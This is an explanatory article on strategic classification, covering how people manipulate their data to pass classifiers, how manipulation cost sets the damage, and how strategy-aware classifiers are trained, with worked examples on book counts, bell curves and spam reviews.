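# Strategy-aware and non-strategic classifiers when people manipulate their data

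## Classifying people who can change their data

Strategic classification is the area of machine learning that deals with people who know a classifier's rule and can change their data to get a better result. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories based on past examples. Banks, universities, employers and insurers use classifiers to make decisions that matter to applicants.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the problem under this name with an example from admissions. Students from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a university that trains a classifier on its past students has good reason to include the number of books. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy books that nobody reads. Once enough parents do this, the number becomes a poor predictor of how well a student will do.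 In public policy this pattern is called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Hardt and colleagues call such behaviour gaming, by which they mean moves that break no rule. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) also deals with false claims, such as many applicants from one high school all reporting that they are top of the class. The same mathematics applies to both kinds of behaviour, and the word manipulation covers both.

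### Features, labels and loss

An *agent* is the person or firm that faces the classifier. The agent's *features* are the numbers that go into the decision, collected in a list $x$: books at home, grades, income. The *label* $y$ is the fact that the *learner*, meaning whoever builds the classifier, would like to know in advance. It is $+1$ for a student who will do well or a borrower who will repay, and $-1$ otherwise. A *linear classifier* gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and a constant, and accepts the agent if the total is positive:

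$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b, \qquad h(x) = \operatorname{sign} f(x).$$

The total $f(x)$ is the agent's score and $h(x)$ is the decision. Most work on manipulation uses linear classifiers. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) gives a reason besides convenience, which is that people can respond to a rule only if they can understand it.

A *loss* function assigns each decision a number that is higher for worse decisions. Podimata's March 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, lists three common ones. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, also penalises decisions that are right by a narrow margin. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side but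 never reaches zero. For a borrower who will repay ($y = 1$) and whose score $f(x)$ is $-1$, the three losses are 1, 2 and about 1.31. Learners usually train with a smooth loss because the 0–1 loss changes only in jumps, so a small adjustment of the weights usually leaves it unchanged.

Training means choosing the weights that make the average loss on a set of past cases small. A low training loss may reflect only the quirks of those cases, so the learner holds some cases back as *validation data* and measures the loss on them too. The difference between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data from the same source is the *generalisation gap*. Validation works as long as future cases resemble past ones. But agents supplied both the training and validation data before the classifier existed, when they had no reason to change anything, so a classifier can pass validation and then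 fail when agents manipulate their data.

### The game

Hardt and colleagues describe the interaction as a game between a "Jury", who builds the classifier, and a "Contestant", who faces it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player publicly commits to a move and the other responds.

1. An agent with true features $x$ and label $y$ comes from some population.
2. The learner, who knows the population only through a sample of labelled cases, publishes a classifier.
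3. The agent studies the classifier and reports features $x'$, which may differ from $x$. The change costs the agent $c(x, x')$, the *manipulation cost*.
4. The learner applies the classifier to $x'$. The decision counts as correct if it matches $y$, the label that the agent had from the start.

The agent's *best response* is the report that leaves the most gain after costs:

$$\Delta_h(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x'} \; \big[\, h(x') - c(x, x') \,\big].$$

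An agent gains 2 by going from rejection ($-1$) to acceptance ($+1$). An agent that the classifier already accepts does not change its features. An agent that would be rejected finds the accepted set of features with the lowest cost of moving, and moves there if that cost is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 the agent gains nothing by moving, and Hardt and colleagues assume that it stays.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that households own between 0 and 200 books, spread evenly, and that the students who will do well are exactly those from homes with 100 or more. Acceptance is worth 2 to a household, and each extra book costs it 0.04 on the same scale, so a household will buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50. If the university publishes a bar of 100 books, every household with 51 to 99 buys enough to reach it, and about a quarter of all households get in with students who will not do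 well. If the university instead sets the bar at 150, households with 101 to 149 books buy enough to reach it, and those with 100 or fewer do not try. The university then admits almost exactly the students it wanted, even though it does not care whether a household owns 150 books.

Podimata separates models in which agents care only about being accepted from models in which they want the highest score they can get. In the first kind, only agents slightly below the threshold manipulate their data. In the second, even agents well above the threshold gain from raising their scores, so manipulation spreads through the whole population. Hossain and colleagues use the second kind, and subtract from each agent's gain both the manipulation cost and a term for the harm from other agents' manipulation, such as the rise in book prices when every parent buys books.

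What the learner wants to minimise is the *strategic loss*, the average loss on reported features against true labels:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\Delta_h(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that the classifier appears in this formula twice. It determines the decision on each report and, through $\Delta_h$, what the agents report. A change of weights that would improve decisions on the current reports may therefore lead the agents to report different data.

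The fixed label in step 4 is the most disputable assumption. Podimata contrasts an applicant who opens more credit cards without becoming more creditworthy with a student who studies harder to reach the bar and becomes a better student. A learner who treats all change as gaming would try to suppress the studying too. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) lets the label change along with the features. It also gives a reason to keep the fixed-label model. When the learner can hardly find out how labels respond to a new classifier, a classifier built on the assumption that all change is gaming is safer than one that ignores people's responses altogether.

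### Four measurements

Comparisons of classifiers in this setting depend on both the training data and the test data. A *non-strategic classifier* is trained on honest reports. A *strategy-aware classifier* is trained on *anticipated* reports, which the learner computes by replacing each agent's honest report with that agent's best response. Either classifier can be tested on honest or manipulated reports. Testing on manipulated reports represents *strategic deployment*, in which agents know the classifier and respond to it. The percentages below are the accuracies in the books example, where the non-strategic bar is 100 and the strategy-aware bar is 150.

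| | Tested on honest reports | Tested on manipulated reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on honest reports** | The benchmark: 100% | Non-strategic classifier under strategic deployment: 75% |
| **Trained on anticipated reports** | Strategy-aware classifier when nobody manipulates, often left out: 75% | Strategy-aware classifier under strategic deployment: 100% |

Levanon and Rosenfeld measure accuracy for three of these cells on real data, a set of short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. The non-strategic classifier is right on 81% of honest reports. When posters manipulate their reports in response to it, its accuracy falls to about 54%, barely above chance. The strategy-aware classifier recovers nearly all of this loss, reaching about 80% on manipulated reports, provided that the cost function is not too close to purely linear. Levanon and Rosenfeld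 computed the manipulated reports from a best-response formula, as is usual in this field, rather than collecting them from spammers, and they trained the strategy-aware classifier against nearly the same formula.

When people manipulate their data, a classifier cannot always match the accuracy possible on honest data. In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's synthetic examples, two groups differ only in their first feature, and the cost of manipulation depends on the sum of the two features. An agent can raise the first feature and lower the second by the same amount at almost no cost, which hides most of the useful information. A linear classifier separates the honest data almost perfectly, but the best one under manipulation gets 72%. Hardt and colleagues call this best attainable accuracy the strategic maximum, and it is the fair standard for a strategy-aware classifier.

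Papers often omit the strategy-aware classifier's results on honest reports. Levanon and Rosenfeld's main experiments don't include them. The main comparison in Hossain and colleagues tests a strategy-aware classifier and a non-strategic one on manipulated reports only. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) trains neural networks in four ways and scores all of them on manipulated data. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports 62.9% for a non-strategic classifier and 88.4% for a standard strategy-aware one, both on manipulated data.

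The right-hand column is enough to choose a classifier if every agent responds as the model predicts. Podimata notes that most of the literature assumes that all agents can, but real populations may be mixed. Suppose that only a share $p$ of the households in the books example would buy books to meet the bar. The bar of 100 then wrongly admits a fraction $0.25p$ of all households, and the bar of 150 wrongly rejects a fraction $0.25(1-p)$. The strategy-aware bar of 150 is therefore better only if more than half of the households are willing to manipulate. Calculating this break-even point requires the missing cell.

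### Where the idea came from

The first models of this kind dealt with criminals and spammers. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) covers spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where an adversary alters the data so that the classifier misses the bad cases. Many early models assumed that the adversary's gain is exactly the learner's loss. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) dropped that assumption. A fraudster wants money, not as many filter failures as possible, so a learner who prepares for pure malice may be needlessly pessimistic.

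In Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 game, the learner and the sender of the data move at the same time, neither knowing the other's choice. The proof of its central theorem, on when such a game has a single equilibrium, had a flaw that Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) acknowledged and repaired in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) let the learner commit first and the sender respond at a cost, and strategic classification inherited this version.

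The 2011 paper also reports a test without simulated manipulation, in which spam filters were trained on samples from the 4,000 oldest emails in each of four collections and tested on later emails. Across the collections, the best game-based filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Most methods performed alike on the one collection that spanned only about three months. The spam was real, but its senders were not responding to these particular filters, so the result reflects both manipulation and all the other changes in email over the years.

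Hardt and colleagues kept the order of moves from Brückner and Scheffer's model but changed much of the rest. Their main examples were students and borrowers instead of spammers, and in many cases both sides benefit, as when a good student gets into a good university. They also defined success on the whole population, whereas Brückner and Scheffer had defined it on the training sample. Hardt and colleagues therefore had to prove that a classifier learned from a sample would work on new agents.

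Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the learner's rule is public. Brückner and colleagues consider full disclosure a pessimistic assumption, since email providers and card companies do not publish their defences. Hardt and colleagues defend the assumption, arguing that secrets leak, that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions, and that the law sometimes requires disclosure.

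*Distribution shift* is a difference between training data and test data. The cause is usually external, as when a recession leaves borrowers unable to repay loans they would otherwise have repaid. Guarantees for such cases usually depend on how far apart the old and new data are, according to *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025). In strategic classification that distance is not given in advance, because the learner's choice of classifier produces the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a broader theory of predictions that change what they predict. Strategic classification is the special case in which the link between an agent's true features and label stays the same and only the reported features change. The link between reported features and labels therefore changes. If the bar is 100 books, nearly every household that reports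 exactly 100 has bought books to reach it.

Retraining on fresh data, the usual response when data shifts for outside reasons, can therefore stall. Suppose a university starts with a bar of 100 books and later learns how every applicant turned out. It finds weak students bunched at exactly 100 and raises the bar to 101, then finds them bunched at 101, and so on. It stops at about 125, where the households that buy enough books to reach the bar include as many good students as weak ones, so on the reported data a higher bar would turn away equal numbers of both. One household in eight still gets in wrongly, although a bar of 150 would sort almost everyone correctly. Perdomo and colleagues call a point where retraining no longer changes the classifier performatively stable, and they prove that, under certain conditions, retraining leads to a stable point with nearly the lowest possible loss.

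## How the cost of manipulation sets the damage to a non-strategic classifier

A non-strategic classifier loses accuracy when agents who should fail change their features just enough to pass. The number who do so depends on the cost of manipulation. An example with two bell curves gives exact figures, and a few variations show which conclusions hold more widely.

### Agents who want to be accepted

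Suppose half of all agents are good (label $+1$), half are bad (label $-1$), and the classifier sees a single feature. The feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, and its mean is 1 among good agents and $-1$ among bad agents. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 that lies below $z$.

On honest data the best cut-off is 0, the value at which good and bad agents are equally common. A good agent falls above 0 with probability $\Phi(1)$, and a bad agent falls below 0 with the same probability, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. A learner who trains on a large honest sample will learn roughly this cut-off.

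Suppose agents can change their feature in response to the classifier. Acceptance is worth 1 to each of them, and moving the feature costs $c$ per unit of distance. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) uses this model, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for credit scores in which each extra point has a fixed cost and losing points is free. No agent will incur a cost above 1 to be accepted, so the furthest anyone will move is $m = 1/c$. At $c = 0.5$, for example, $m = 2$. An agent at $-1.5$ can reach the cut-off at 0 for a cost of 0.75, which leaves a net gain of 0.25, while an agent at $-2.5$ would incur a cost of 1.25 and so doesn't move.

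Everyone whose true feature is above $-m$ therefore gets in. A good agent does so with probability $\Phi(1+m)$, and a bad agent stays out with probability $\Phi(1-m)$. Because the two classes are equally large, the accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(1+m) + \Phi(1-m)\big].$$

| Cost per unit, $c$ | Furthest move, $m$ | Good agents who get in | Bad agents who get in | Accuracy with cut-off 0 | Accuracy with cut-off $m$ |
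|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to move | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 89.4% | 22.7% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 51.1% | 84.1% |

At high cost the damage is very small. The first agents to cross the cut-off come from just below it, where there are nearly as many good agents as bad ones, so accepting them corrects almost as many errors as it causes. The lost accuracy is roughly $0.12/c^2$ in this range, so halving the cost quadruples the damage, from 0.7 percentage points at $c = 4$ to 2.9 at $c = 2$. At lower costs the agents who cross come from further down, where nearly everyone is bad, and accuracy drops steeply. It levels off at 50% once the classifier accepts everyone, because half of all agents are good. The drop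 in accuracy that Levanon and Rosenfeld measured on spam reviews is about as large as the one in this example at $c = 0.5$.

The same calculation works for any two normal classes with equal spread, and the damage depends on how $m$ compares with the distance between the classes. If the means are $-2$ and $2$ instead, honest accuracy is 97.7%, and a move of 1 lowers it by only 5.7 points instead of 10.3. But a move of 3 lowers it by 39.8 points instead of 33.0, because the classifier starts with more accuracy to lose. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, derive the same formula for learners who assume the wrong cost. This applies to non-strategic classifiers because ignoring manipulation amounts to assuming that its cost is infinite. A later section covers wrong cost assumptions in general.

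### Raising the cut-off

The last column of the table comes from moving the published cut-off from 0 to $m$. Agents will change their feature by at most $m$, so an agent can reach the new cut-off only if its true feature is 0 or more. The classifier therefore accepts exactly the agents that a cut-off of 0 would accept on honest data, whatever $c$ is.

Raising the cut-off by a smaller amount recovers part of the lost accuracy, and raising it too far loses accuracy again. At $c = 1$, accuracy is 73.9% with a cut-off of 0, 81.2% at 0.5, 84.1% at 1 and 73.9% at 2. Milli and colleagues prove that, when worse outcomes are free to reach and better ones cost progressively more, accuracy rises until the cut-off reaches its best value under manipulation and falls beyond it. Under the same conditions, that value is never below the best cut-off on honest data.

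With several features, the right shift is the largest rise in score that an agent can afford. If cost depends on straight-line distance and $\omega$ is the list of the classifier's weights, that rise is $m\|\omega\|$, where $\|\omega\|$ is the length of $\omega$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that subtracting this amount from every score gives each agent the decision that the original classifier would have made on the agent's honest report. Their argument has two halves:

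- An agent that the original classifier accepts either still passes or falls short by no more than the affordable rise, so it moves and passes.
- An agent that the original classifier rejects would need more than the affordable rise, so it does not move and fails.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* gives the equivalent shift when each feature has its own cost per unit of change. Agents then put their whole manipulation budget into the feature that raises their score most per unit of cost, and the cut-off has to rise by the resulting increase in score.

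So a learner who knows the costs can, in principle, undo the damage completely. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that known manipulation makes classification no harder statistically. The proof requires a finite limit on how far agents can raise their scores before the cost outweighs the benefit. No such limit exists under the purely linear costs that Levanon and Rosenfeld warn about, where agents can raise their scores at no cost by trading one feature for another, so no cut-off is high enough to exclude them.

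### Agents who want a high score

The agents in Hossain and colleagues' model want the highest score they can get, as borrowers do when a lender offers better terms for every extra point. Without the term for harm from other agents, which a later section adds, an agent's payoff is

$$g\,f(x') - \alpha\,\|x' - x\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the score, $g$ is what one extra point of score is worth to the agent, and $\alpha$ is the intensity of the manipulation cost.

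To find the best report, take one feature $j$ with weight $\omega_j$. Raising it by $\delta$ adds $g\omega_j\delta$ to the agent's gain and costs $\alpha\delta^2$. The first small step costs almost nothing, but each further step costs more than the one before, at a rate of $2\alpha\delta$. The agent stops when this rate equals the benefit $g\omega_j$, which happens at $\delta = g\omega_j/(2\alpha)$. (If the weight is negative, the agent lowers the feature by the same rule.) Doing this for every feature gives

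$$x' = x + \frac{g\,\omega}{2\alpha}, \qquad f(x') - f(x) = \frac{g\,\|\omega\|^2}{2\alpha}.$$

The *displacement*, the distance between true and reported features, is $g\|\omega\|/(2\alpha)$, so doubling the cost halves it. Neither the displacement nor the rise in score depends on the agent's own features $x$, so if $g$ is the same for everyone, every applicant gains the same number of points. Their ranking is unchanged, and only the cut-off is wrong. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) calls this a location family, the statistical term for a set of distributions that have the same shape and differ only in position.

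In the two-class example, with $g = 1$ and a weight of 1, a displacement of $1/(2\alpha)$ lowers the non-strategic classifier's accuracy as much as a furthest move of the same length. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to $c = 1$ and gives an accuracy of 73.9%. Subtracting $1/(2\alpha)$ from every score restores the accuracy to 84.1%.

Doubling all of a classifier's weights and its constant leaves its decisions on honest data unchanged. Agents who want only acceptance would not react, but agents who want a high score would manipulate more, because each unit of a feature now adds twice as many points. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, with $g = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Each agent who wants a high score moves a distance of 1 and gains 1 point. With weights of 1.2 and 1.6, each moves a distance of 2 and gains 4 points, equivalent to 2 points on the old scale.

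How steeply manipulation grows with the weights depends on the form of the cost. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) considers costs equal to distance raised to a power $r$ and divided by $r$. With $r = 2$, the rise in score grows with the square of the weights' length, as above, and with $r = 1.5$ it grows with the cube. At $r = 1$, where cost is plain distance, agents do not move at all if the length of the weights is at most 1. Beyond that they have no best response, because each further step costs the same and adds the same amount to their score, so they always gain by moving further. Agents who want only acceptance still move a limited distance under this cost, because they gain nothing by going past the cut-off. To avoid unlimited movement, models with score-seeking agents usually square the distance.

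Perdomo and colleagues applied the squared-distance model to a public set of credit records, where the score predicts default, so applicants want a low one. Applicants could change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. When the lender retrained the classifier repeatedly, the weights settled within a few rounds if the cost of manipulation was high, but never settled if it was low enough.

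*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds a related threshold for predictions that come as a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. Under the squared-distance model, when the manipulation cost is low, agents can shift their features at least as fast as the learner changes the weights, and the paper proves that no informative set can then keep its guarantee. Above a certain cost, informative sets can keep it, though they may be wider than those a non-strategic learner would use.

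### Where even the best classifier loses

In these examples, shifting the cut-off repairs all the damage because all agents can raise their scores by the same amount. When some agents can raise their scores more than others, manipulation also changes their ranking. Dong and colleagues study the extreme case, in which only bad agents manipulate. For example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, but ordinary senders do not.

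Under that assumption, in the two-class example with acceptance-seeking agents at $c = 1$, the non-strategic cut-off of 0 is right 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% when good agents manipulate too. Accuracy falls because good agents no longer correct the classifier's mistakes by moving. The best possible cut-off is now 0.5, which is right only 69.1% of the time. At $c = 0.5$, every cut-off gives exactly 50% accuracy. A strategy-aware learner with perfect knowledge of the costs gains almost nothing here, because low-cost manipulation has made bad agents indistinguishable from good ones.

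Information is also lost when features have a maximum. Test scores stop at full marks, so *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models them as numbers between 0 and an upper limit. Hossain and colleagues restrict every feature to values between 0 and 1. A learner that needs a cut-off above the maximum cannot set one.

In the books example from the previous section, good students come from homes with at least 100 of a possible 200 books. Suppose the application form accepts no number above 200.

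| Cost per book | Most books a household will buy | Accuracy with bar at 100 | Best bar | Accuracy with best bar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 90% | 120 | 100% | 10 points |
| 0.04 | 50 | 75% | 150 | 100% | 25 points |
| 0.02 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 100% | 50 points |
| 0.013 | 150 | 50% | 200 | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.01 | 200 | 50% | none helps | 50% | 0 points |

The university can keep raising its threshold as the cost of manipulation falls to 0.02. Below that, it would need a threshold above 200. At 0.013, households with 60 and 160 books can both report 200, which makes their applications identical. At 0.01, almost anyone can report 200, and no rule can separate the students.

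The table also shows that higher cost does not always narrow the gap between the two kinds of classifier. Higher cost never hurts the non-strategic classifier in this example, since fewer bad students manipulate their way over a fixed bar. As long as the strategy-aware classifier can undo all the manipulation, its accuracy stays constant and the gap shrinks as cost rises, as it does throughout the two-class table. When the cost is so low that both classifiers fail, raising it helps the strategy-aware one first, so the gap widens before it narrows. A small gap can therefore mean either that manipulation is rare or that it has made the feature uninformative. Accuracy on manipulated reports distinguishes the two cases. In the books example, both classifiers are close to 100% when manipulation is rare and at 50% when the feature is uninformative.

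If some features are harder to change than others, the learner can rely more on those. Milli and colleagues give the example of ranking pages on a social network, where a robust classifier would put little weight on the number of likes, even if likes predict quality well when nobody is gaming them.

With score-seeking agents, smaller weights help too. Suppose there is one feature between 0 and 1, agents at 0.5 or above are good, $g = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With a weight of 1, everyone wants to move up by 1, so every agent reports the maximum. With a weight of 0.1, agents move up by only 0.1. Those above 0.9 all report the maximum, but they are all good, and a cut-off at a reported value of 0.6 separates the classes perfectly.

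### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

However, small weights can produce a high hinge loss, which penalises correct decisions with a narrow margin. In the example just given, all scores lie within 0.06 of the cut-off, so the hinge loss is close to 1 for every agent, even though the classifier's accuracy is 100%. Training on hinge loss would therefore favour larger weights, despite the additional manipulation they cause.

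Cost also affects loss and accuracy differently. The next table uses the two bell curves again, with score-seeking agents, $g = 1$ and a non-strategic classifier with weight 1 and cut-off 0. The cost halves with each row.

| Cost intensity, $\alpha$ | Displacement | Accuracy | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to move | 0 | 84.1% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 83.4% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81.2% | 0.45 |
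| 0.5 | 1 | 73.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 57.9% | 1.01 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 50.1% | 2.00 |
| 0.0625 | 8 | 50.0% | 4.00 |

Accuracy has a floor because a bad agent above the cut-off counts as one mistake no matter how high it scores, while hinge loss keeps growing with the agent's score. Between the last two rows, the loss doubles but accuracy hardly changes. A chart of losses would therefore exaggerate the benefit of raising the cost from 0.0625 to 0.125, and would suggest that the damage grows without limit as the cost falls. If features have a maximum value, the loss levels off too.

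With acceptance-seeking agents, accuracy and average hinge loss can rank classifiers in opposite orders. These agents stop exactly at the cut-off, where the score is 0 and the hinge loss is 1 whether the agent is good or bad. At $c = 1$, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 improves accuracy from 73.9% to 84.1%. But the average hinge loss worsens from 0.47 to 0.55, because many good agents who used to pass comfortably now only just pass, and others pass by a smaller margin. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore warn that their proof covers accuracy, which the shift preserves, but not the hinge or logistic loss that learners use in training.

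Loss and accuracy do not always disagree. Perdomo and colleagues tracked both through repeated retraining in a credit simulation where agents want a good score, and found that loss was a good guide to accuracy. This fits the bell-curve example with score-seeking agents, where subtracting the right amount from every score restores both the original loss of 0.40 and the original accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also model score-seeking agents and compare their classifiers by loss. Their curves can show which classifier performs better at a given manipulation cost, but the height of a curve at low cost is a poor guide to how many more people the non-strategic classifier gets wrong.

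## How a classifier is trained to expect manipulation

Standard training compares candidate classifiers on one fixed set of past cases. Once agents respond to the classifier, this comparison is wrong because each candidate would face different reports. A larger sample of honest reports doesn't help. In the books example, it only makes the learner more confident in the bar of 100. The learner needs each candidate's loss on the reports agents would submit in response to it. Past data don't contain those reports, so the learner has to predict them or deploy a classifier and observe them.

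### Searching for the best threshold on cost

Hardt and colleagues predict the reports from a cost function that the learner knows. Their main algorithm covers *separable* costs. In the simplest case, every possible application $x$ has a price $g(x)$, and changing $x$ into $x'$ costs the difference in price if $x'$ is dearer and nothing if it is not:

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; g(x') - g(x)\}.$$

Suppose that a book costs 0.04 and a music certificate 0.2, on a scale where acceptance is worth 2. The university accepts applicants with at least 100 books and 3 certificates. The cheapest application that passes has a price of 4.6, so a household gets in if its own application has a price above 2.6. No other detail of the rule affects who gets in. A simpler rule that accepts every application with a price of 4.6 or more would admit exactly the same households. Every rule has an equivalent of this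 kind, so the learner only has to find the best threshold on price:

1. Compute the price $g(x_i)$ of each labelled case.
2. List the candidate thresholds $g(x_i) + 2$, one for each case, and add one that nobody can reach. Between two neighbouring candidates the set of admitted cases stays the same, so there is no need to check any others.
3. For each candidate $s$, count the errors that result if every case with a price above $s - 2$ gets in.
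4. Publish the threshold with the fewest errors.

Given enough cases, this method comes close to the strategic maximum whatever rule links features to labels, even one that no efficient algorithm could learn from honest data. Manipulation erases the fine detail of such rules, so the classifier doesn't have to learn it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) contains a related result, that separable costs reduce even the richest class of classifiers to a very simple one.

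The strategic maximum may be low, however, because agents can trade one feature for another at no cost, as under the purely linear costs described earlier. This assumption is unrealistic for households, which cannot exchange certificates for books without losing value. Separable costs fit spammers better. Hardt and colleagues define the cost of a message as the revenue a spammer loses by toning it down, for instance by removing a link to malware.

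The method extends to agents who have several ways to manipulate, each with a separable cost, and who choose the one with the lowest cost. With $m$ cases and $k$ ways, the computing time is of the order of $m^k$, so it grows steeply with $k$. Any cost function on a finite population can be written in this form, but it may need as many ways as there are pairs of possible applications.

Hardt and colleagues prove that some such limit is unavoidable. Even if the learner knows every agent's true label and the cost behaves like an ordinary distance, getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in all cases unless P = NP. The proof turns logic puzzles into populations of agents, so it concerns the worst case over all distances and all classifiers. Linear classifiers with straight-line distance are much easier to handle.

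### Putting the agents' response inside the training loop

Levanon and Rosenfeld drop the requirement that costs be separable and ask only that they be convex, meaning that each further step costs at least as much as the one before. Their method, strategic empirical risk minimisation (SERM), minimises the average strategic loss, defined earlier, on the training sample. A learner can add a penalty to avoid classifiers that are accurate but make good applicants incur high costs to be accepted.

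The strategic loss is hard to minimise because the predicted reports jump. An agent slightly too far from the boundary stays where it is, but if the learner lowers the bar a little, the agent leaps to the boundary. Training by gradients, in which the learner repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, needs reports that change gradually. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore simulate agents who maximise a smooth version of the decision,

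$$\sigma_\tau(z) = \tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau + 1)^2 + 1} \;-\; \tfrac12\sqrt{(z/\tau - 1)^2 + 1},$$

where $z$ is the score. This function rises from $-1$ to $+1$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how gradually. At low temperatures it is close to the real yes/no decision.

The first square root is convex (it curves upwards), and the second, with its minus sign, is concave (it curves downwards). A concave function is easy to maximise because any peak is its highest point. Only the first square root keeps the agent's payoff from being concave. The *convex-concave procedure* replaces that term with its tangent line at the current guess, finds the best report for the simplified payoff, and uses that report as the next guess. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the agent's payoff cannot get worse between rounds. The procedure ends at a report that no small change would improve.

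For example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature with weight 1 and cut-off 0, an agent starts at $-0.5$, and the cost of moving is the squared distance. If the agent faced a real yes/no decision, it would move to 0, because the move would cost 0.25 and gain it 2.

- At $\tau = 1$ the guesses run $-0.50$, $-0.20$, $-0.15$, and the next round changes the result by less than 0.01. The simulated agent stops short of the cut-off, because the smooth decision rewards each step only gradually and the last steps do not pay.
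- At $\tau = 0.2$ it ends at about 0.26, beyond the cut-off.
- At $\tau = 0.05$ it stays near $-0.49$. The smooth decision now closely resembles the real one, but it is almost flat at that distance, so the procedure finds no slope to climb.

A lower temperature therefore does not always give a better prediction. Levanon and Rosenfeld use a temperature of 1 in training and 0.2 for the simulated agents in their tests.

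The learner also has to work out how the loss changes with the weights, including through changes in the reports. Suppose agents want a high score and, as in an earlier example, each raises its feature by the weight $w$. At $w = 1$, a bad agent with a true feature of $-1.5$ reports $-0.5$ and scores $-0.5$. If its report stayed fixed, raising the weight to 1.1 would lower its score to $-0.55$, which is the right direction for a bad agent. But at the new weight the agent reports $-0.4$, and its score rises to $-0.44$. A learner that ignores this response would adjust the weight in the wrong direction.

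To calculate this effect, SERM uses the fact that the slope of the agent's payoff is zero at its best report. When the weights change slightly, the report must change by just enough to bring the slope back to zero. Software for convex optimisation can derive the size of that change automatically from the last round of the procedure. The whole method looks like this:

```
choose starting weights w and constant b
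repeat until the loss on validation data stops falling:
    for each batch of training cases (x, y):

        # predict the report r of each agent
        r = x
        repeat until r stops changing:
            T = tangent, at r, to the convex part of the smooth decision
            r = report that maximises
                T + concave part of the smooth decision - cost of moving from x

        # compare the decisions on these reports with the true labels
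        L = average loss of the scores w·r + b against y

        # adjust the classifier
        G = gradient of L in w and b, including their effect on r
        move w and b a small step against G

return w and b
```

In most of Levanon and Rosenfeld's runs, the inner loop ended within five rounds and the training within seven passes over the data.

SERM requires the score to be linear only in the features that agents can change. In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's tests, a neural network predicts bankruptcy from several periods of a firm's accounts. The firm can alter only the latest figures, so these enter the score linearly, while the network processes the earlier ones nonlinearly.

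*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* removes this restriction by treating the agent's problem as a search for the passing report with the lowest manipulation cost, which must be below 2. A final check leaves the agent at its true features if the search returns a report that fails or costs too much. The method can therefore miss agents who could game the classifier, but it never wrongly predicts that an agent could. Misses can be common. For a linear classifier on bank customer data, an older method, in which simulated agents seek a high score, found that 3% of agents could change the classifier's decision, while the new method found 24%.

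The same paper compares neural networks trained with and without the part of the gradient that passes through the reports. Including that part raised accuracy on seven of nine datasets, by about four points at most, but lowered it by more than 20 points on one. The full gradient is correct in principle, but it did not reliably improve accuracy on these networks.

### Retraining after each deployment

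A learner who doesn't know the agents' costs can deploy a classifier, collect the new reports along with the true labels, retrain, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. The learner doesn't need a model of the agents, but has to find out how each case turned out, and any bad classifiers deployed along the way affect real people. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that in fields such as financial regulation, repeated deployment may be too costly or technically impossible.

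Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move, on average, when the weights change by one unit. For agents who want a high score and pay for squared distance, it is $g/(2\alpha)$, so doubling the manipulation cost halves it.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the weights or the data change.
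- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

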